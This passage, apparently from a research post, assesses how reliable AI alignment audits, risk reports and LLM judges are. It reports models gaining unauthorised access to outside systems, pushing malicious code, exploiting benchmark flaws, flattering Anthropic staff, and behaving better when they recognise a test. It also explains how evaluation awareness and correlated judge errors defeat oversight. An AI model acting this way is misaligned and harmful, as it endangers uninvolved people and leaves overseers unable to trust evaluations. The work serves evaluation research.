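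The agent with Petri's transcripts recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the agent with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the Petri agent succeeded in 37 audits and the chat agent in 60. If an auditor ran both agents separately, and all models with the same behaviour were equally hard, the formula for joint misses implies that both would fail in 14.5 per cent of audits across the two behaviours. Two rounds of chat alone would both fail in 27 per cent, and two rounds with Petri in 15 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to show a contrast, so the benefit of combining the agents is probably smaller across all 14.

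Yet the agent with Petri did worse overall. It could still chat with the model, but it relied on the transcripts and questioned the model only about a third as often. Giving an investigator another method can therefore make it miss faults it would otherwise have found. Separate investigations avoid this but take twice the resources.

These figures don't measure how often an audit raises a false alarm, because the benchmark has no sound models as controls. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A company with a new model does not know whether there is anything to find, and would have to decide which of ten guesses to believe.

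The way researchers plant a fault also affects how well validation methods appear to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a fault into a model often damages it in other ways. In one collection of models, the planted rule was in place, but conversational quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's score, and the naturalness of the written reasoning to 46.7 per cent. In another collection, of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Testing on damaged models may therefore make the logit lens look less useful than it would be on undamaged ones. Tests on planted faults could also overstate its usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than naturally acquired ones.

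### One judgement from several kinds of evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows how a company combines such evidence about its own models. The part on misalignment has eight main claims. They cover, among other things, hidden capabilities, known misalignment, unknown misalignment and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One of them is that the list of threats is sufficient, the same condition that a table of possible failures needs. Most of these claims are complementary, but below the third claim the evidence is corroborating:

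```
Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely
  |-- Experience with earlier models: unlikely
  |-- Experience with adversarially designed training: somewhat unlikely
  |-- Training processes used for these models: somewhat unlikely
  |-- Alignment assessment of these models: unlikely
```

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four judgements that support it. That is reasonable only if the four are at least partly independent, and some of them are clearly related. If earlier models had a hidden fault that their assessments missed, experience with those models is misleading, and the current assessment may miss the same fault for the same reason. The evidence about training processes is the most independent of the four, but it supports only "somewhat unlikely".

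Comparisons between models create another link. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic argued that the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. Such a comparison saves work but passes on any mistake in the older rating. By September, Anthropic had rated the risk low instead of very low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the real internet.

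Outside reviewers can add independence, depending on what they get to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR, working only from the report itself. Reviewers with only the report can find weak reasoning but not a wrong measurement. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

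### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests usually have different gaps, such as covering too few subjects or stopping after a few messages. But a model that recognises when it is being tested can defeat all of them through that one ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous tendency. A test has an 80 per cent chance of exposing it if the model takes the situation to be real, and a 10 per cent chance if the model recognises the situation as a test. The model recognises half of all tests. If it recognises each one independently of the others, ten tests will all miss the tendency 0.25 per cent of the time. If it is equally likely to recognise all ten or none, they will all miss it 17 per cent of the time.

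Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model may consider this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the results are worthless. Anthropic's own measure, which cheema takes from the system card, is narrower. It is the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings suggest that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. This share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which a reader needs to correct the test results.

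In a small experiment that measured the effect, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. If every test in a set were identifiable as a test in this way, the set would understate Fable 5.2's rate almost fivefold. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2 clearly failed the invariance check in this experiment. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, so good behaviour in an obvious trap may be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

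A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes progress hard to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of real people uninvolved in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed the evaluation. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, because good results would fit both explanations.

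Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real, but good behaviour under the same belief deserves much less weight.

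### Do data and features escape the problem?

Evidence from the documents that developers trained a model on, or from a review of its training tasks, does not depend on what the model concludes during a test. Part of the training data is less reliable as evidence, however. When developers train with rewards, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and it may behave differently in tasks that look artificial.

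Developers can also weaken this evidence by adjusting the training to get a clean result, just as a clustering index means less when the loss rewards it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) relies on monitoring of training tasks and training data, and discusses the risk of contamination or "Goodharting".

A model's internal features can reveal that it is aware of a test even when it never mentions this, which its answers could not reveal. But auditors have to record activations while the model processes something, usually a test prompt, and a tendency that depends on a special situation may leave no trace there. In AuditBench, for example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the tools for examining the models' internals, most of which took activations from 50 general prompts, helped to find this behavior.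 An agent that made the models write the user's messages did find it, because the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. For the two models with weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one and 14 of 16 audits of the other.

Internal evidence would help more in explaining behaviour than in replacing behavioural tests. An engineer could suppress the features that represent "this is a test" and run the same tasks again, just as one could set a lane-change network's features to zero. If bad behaviour increased, the model had probably been behaving better because it recognised the test. The engineer would also need to suppress unrelated features for comparison, since any change to the activations may affect the model's behaviour.

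### When one model grades another

Language models also serve as test oracles, including for evidence about a model's internals. In AuditBench, a judge model decides whether an audit succeeded, and another judge model scores Anthropic's readings of model internals for signs of test awareness. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If these models make similar mistakes, validation methods that look different can fail at the same time.

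*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect on grading. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it gives the same answer itself. Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of questions and its judge on 80 per cent. They are both right on 65 per cent, and give the same wrong answer on 12 per cent. The judge then marks 77 per cent of the model's answers as correct. It also marks the model wrong when only the model is right, which is why the judges underrated models more accurate than themselves.

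Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate type of automatic grader. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one decision model. A second vendor's decision model made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded work. Passing doubtful cases to another judge therefore brought only small gains. The study could not determine the cause. Shared training could explain the result, but so could unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. In that case, the instructions would be as much at fault as the judges.

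*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. It proposes using the judge's error rates in the calculation. If a judge flags a share p of transcripts, catches a share t of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad transcripts is

(p − f) / (t − f).

With p = 2 per cent, t = 60 per cent and f = 1.5 per cent, this gives about 0.85 per cent, less than half of what the judge reported. The correction needs t and f from cases that people have graded. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends this calibration for every pair of model and judge, because a judge that is reliable for one model may share the errors of another.

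Anthropic's search for further cybersecurity incidents shows how much can depend on the share of incidents a search detects. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. To estimate the share detected, people could write a hundred invented incidents, hide them among the transcripts and count how many Claude reports.
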